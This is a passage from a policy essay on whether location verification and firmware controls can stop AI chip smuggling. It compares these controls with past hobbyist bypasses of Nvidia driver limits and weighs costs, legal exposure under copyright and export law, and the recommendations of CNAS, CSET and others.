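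According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher total equals the price of roughly 250 to 350 smuggled chips. Inspections would cost extra, and CSET calls the overall cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial".

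### How smugglers differ from hobbyists

Advanced AI chips are much easier to register than GeForce cards. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Many of them go to a small number of companies with huge data centers. These companies need repairs, software updates and future deliveries from Nvidia, and would risk losing them by tampering with a check, while no GeForce owner risked anything comparable by patching the driver to remove the encoding limit.

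The buyers of diverted chips are a different group because they already do without official support, so the threat of losing it means little to them. According to Grunewald, they range from customers buying a handful of GPUs to data centers taking 10,000 at once. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced likely routes into China through university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia and the companies behind an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips.

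AI chip users still need working software. New AI models sometimes require new versions of Nvidia's software, just as new games gave passthrough users a reason to update an old driver. But a company that trains its own models can adapt them to the software it has. It could keep the same version for years and pay engineers to fix what breaks.

Chip smuggling involves enough money to pay for a lot of engineering, whereas the encoding patch depended on a few volunteers. Tavenner's October 2026 CSET article, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million that went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

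A government might also help users get around checks on AI chips. Rohlf expects a state to extract the firmware and look for flaws in it, and to try to steal the source code and reach the engineers who wrote it. The criminal group Lapsus$ has already stolen source code from Nvidia. O'Gara and colleagues want mechanisms to withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A distributor in Malaysia who diverts chips but wants to keep buying them is covertly adversarial and has to hide the diversion, which a ping makes harder. Once the chips are in a Chinese data center whose operator doesn't care who knows, the setting is openly adversarial, and the operator loses nothing by ignoring the pings. Only a measure that affects the chip itself, such as an expiring license, would still matter there.

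### What the law adds

Breaking Nvidia's driver license is mainly a matter between Nvidia and the user, but Section 1201 of the US copyright act can also apply. It forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. Someone who breaks this rule willfully and for profit faces up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offense.

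Section 1201 probably doesn't cover the encoding patch. The cap controls how many jobs a card will accept, and an encoder circuit isn't a copyrighted work. The driver is copyrighted, but anyone who has installed it can already read the file. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers rejected other companies' toner cartridges, but anyone who bought a printer could read the program in its memory, so the check did not control access to that program.

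Another appeals court, which covers Nvidia's home state of California, read the section more broadly in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played a computer game automatically. Section 1201 also has an exception for some reverse engineering done to make separate programs work together. No court seems to have ruled on any of the Nvidia patches.

EU law gives users somewhat more freedom. The EU's software directive lets a lawful user decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) when this is necessary to make an independently written program work with it, and a license can't remove that right. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors. Removing a session cap fits neither purpose well, since Nvidia added the cap deliberately.

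A 2024 ruling by the same court, *Sony v. Datel*, dealt with something closer to the passthrough workaround. Datel's software changed values that a game stored in memory while running but left the game's code alone, and the court found that the directive does not protect such values. By similar reasoning, giving a driver a false hypervisor name probably doesn't infringe the driver's copyright, though it may still break a contract.

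Nvidia doesn't seem to have tested any of this. No takedown request from Nvidia against the encoding patch or vgpu_unlock has come to light, though it could have made one privately. An undated listing of *nvidia-patch* shows that developers had updated it only 11 days earlier, and TechPowerUp openly offered the patch in its driver installer. A successful copyright notice would have taken the project offline, at least temporarily. Nvidia may have doubted its legal case or thought the lost sales too small to justify a public fight with its customers.

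Export law carries much heavier penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who willfully violates the rules can get up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. The rules already forbid false statements to BIS and actions meant to evade the controls, so tampering with a location check to hide a diversion could be a crime without any new law. They also forbid people to service a chip they know was exported illegally, which makes it legally risky for a repair company to help.

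These penalties will deter people whom US authorities or friendly governments can reach. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case that reportedly involved smuggled chips, according to Transformer. An engineer in China who alters a driver for a local data center has much less to fear, and may never need to travel abroad.

### The locks that nobody writes about

Users got past six of the seven limits in the comparison, at least in part, but that fraction doesn't give the odds that a check on AI chips will fail. The patches in this history are famous because they worked, and a failed attempt usually leaves only an unanswered forum thread. Nobody has listed all of Nvidia's restrictions or counted how many people tried to remove each one and gave up.

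This bias mostly affects what we can conclude about hardware and firmware. Owners haven't turned on the third encoder in the RTX 4090 or got vGPU to run on Ampere GeForce cards, and many other locks may have held so well that they never made the news. The prediction about host software is better supported, because the owner can replace the code that makes the decision, regardless of how many people actually do.

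Apple's Secure Enclave is the usual example of a lock that has lasted. It is a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that accepts only legitimate firmware and operating systems, and CNAS (2024) called it highly reliable. Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up in recent years but doubts that this is good evidence about export controls, because someone trying to get around them would invest far more than someone trying to unlock a phone. Most phone owners also want the module to work because it protects them against thieves, whereas a smuggler wants the check on an AI chip to fail.

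Hobbyists publish their successful bypasses, so the public record of driver patches overrepresents success. The record for AI chips may have the opposite bias, because smugglers hide their successes and the public will mostly hear about the ones who got caught. A location check could have an excellent public record for years while a few well-funded groups were defeating it.

### Prevention or leads?

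In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) describe the GeForce block on P2P as a "soft lock" in Nvidia's driver, and warn that tiny corp's modified driver could make Chinese data centers built from gaming cards more effective. They see this as part of a broader failure of export controls that focus on hardware. Their main example is Tencent, a Chinese company that used better software to train a strong model on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time.

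The tiny corp example is a good reason not to count a driver restriction as a lasting limit on what a chip can do. It is weaker evidence about location checks, because tiny corp had to change only what the driver allowed and didn't have to pass a check by a remote server. The practical gain from P2P was also small in at least one test.

Researchers who study AI chips directly disagree partly because they want different things from a check. Rohlf evaluates on-chip controls as a barrier and concludes that they must be nearly perfect to have long-term value. He adds that an adversary would choose chips without the controls if any were available. This is a serious objection to licensing only new chips when hundreds of thousands of older ones are already in circulation.

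CNAS acknowledged in 2024 that commercial security features need strengthening before anyone relies on them against determined opponents. It still recommended early firmware licenses as an extra precaution for exports to risky destinations. The next step would be chips that show permanent signs of tampering, which could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. By 2025 CNAS was recommending software location checks so that owners could prove their chips were not in China.

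CSET reaches a similar but more guarded conclusion. It expects pings, backed by inspections, to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks the pings' significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It would let companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* objects that attaching the Chip Security Act to the defense bill is limiting debate on it.

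The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, reassures companies that the location software would be "transparent and controlled by the chip's owner", and Nvidia defends optional features that the user controls. Owner control addresses fears about spying and kill switches, but it also let people remove the limits on GeForce cards. A ping can safely give owners some of that control, letting them read the software, install it and see what it sends, as long as the key stays in the chip and someone else's server measures the delay.
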